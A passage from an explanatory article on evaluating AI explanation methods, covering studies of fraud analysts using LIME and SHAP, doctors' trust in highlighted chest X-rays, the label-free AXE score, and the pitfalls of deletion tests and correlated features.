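| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83.2% |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 82.7% |
| Details, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81.2% |

The model's score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding LIME brought no significant improvement, and random features gave similar results. SHAP and a third method didn't improve decisions either, and slowed the analysts down by about 15 seconds per purchase.

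An earlier experiment with the same analysts found that explanations raised accuracy. It used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases and did not account for their value. Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real fraud rate of 15%. They measured lost revenue by counting a missed fraud as three times the purchase's value and a wrongly blocked purchase as 0.8 times its value.

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit of LIME over random features. With 500 purchases per condition, the margin of error on the difference in accuracy is nearly five percentage points. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with the random and irrelevant features last, and by then they may have learned to ignore unhelpful lists.

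Yet the analysts were less confident in their decisions with random features than with the real explanation methods, and gave much lower ratings to the information they had. The order of the conditions can't easily explain this, because ratings generally rose as the experiment went on. So experts probably find real explanations more convincing than random ones, although the comparison pooled LIME with the other two methods. The analysts never marked the features they considered important, so the study can't provide an overlap score.

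### What doctors trust

Convincing explanations can also mislead experts. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students chest X-rays with highlighted regions. Each explanation came with a very high or very low faithfulness score, and the highlights were either on the relevant part of the lung or elsewhere. The participants then rated from −2 to 2 whether they would recommend the model.

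| Change in the explanation | Doctors' trust | Students' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights move to the right place, high faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Highlights move to the right place, low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| Faithfulness rises, highlights in the right place | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| Faithfulness rises, highlights in the wrong place | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two results were statistically significant. The first is sensible, because a faithful explanation that highlights the wrong place is a good reason to reject a model. The second is worrying, because the location of the highlights raised the doctors' trust by more than a point even when the explanation hardly reflected the model. In that case, the location provides almost no information about the model.

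Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with their knowledge, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for laypeople is thin, since only one of four tests, including those from a similar task with butterflies, found a significant effect of faithfulness on their trust. The researchers also drew the highlights by hand and made up the faithfulness scores, so doctors might react differently to LIME's scattered patches.

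The doctors' behaviour is a problem for the argument that users need explanations they can check. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge is useful only if the explanation is faithful, and these doctors gave too little consideration to faithfulness even when they had a score for it. LIME's standard display of weights doesn't show how faithful those weights are.

### Scores that need no expert labels

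Rawal and colleagues propose AXE, a way to evaluate explanations of tabular models without ground-truth labels for which features matter. It measures how well the top features in an explanation predict the model's own output across the dataset. If LIME lists glucose and age for a diabetes prediction, AXE measures how accurately those two columns alone can predict the model's outputs. AXE doesn't use expert opinion, and the same list can score differently for a different model.

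Deletion tests don't need experts either, but they feed the model unnatural inputs, which can make the results badly misleading. When Wang and Wang masked pixels in photographs, a network's performance fell faster if they masked random pixels than if they started with those that Grad-CAM ranked highest. Random masking probably damages the whole picture, while Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels lie close together.

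AXE avoids this problem by using only real data. Rawal and colleagues also report that it can detect "fairwashing", in which a developer manipulates explanations to hide a model's use of a feature such as race. A manipulated explanation could get a high overlap score, since it might list exactly the features an expert would want to see.

The weakness of using only real data is that features often occur together. Suppose the first hospital network predicts pneumonia exactly when an X-ray has the scanner mark, and 50 of 100 X-rays have one. A shadow appears in 45 of the X-rays with a mark and in 5 of those without. The mark predicts the network's output perfectly, but the shadow also predicts it correctly 90% of the time, even though the network never uses the shadow. If marks and shadows always appeared together, a score based on prediction alone could not show which one the network uses.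 Painting over the shadow would show that the network doesn't use it, because the prediction would stay the same.
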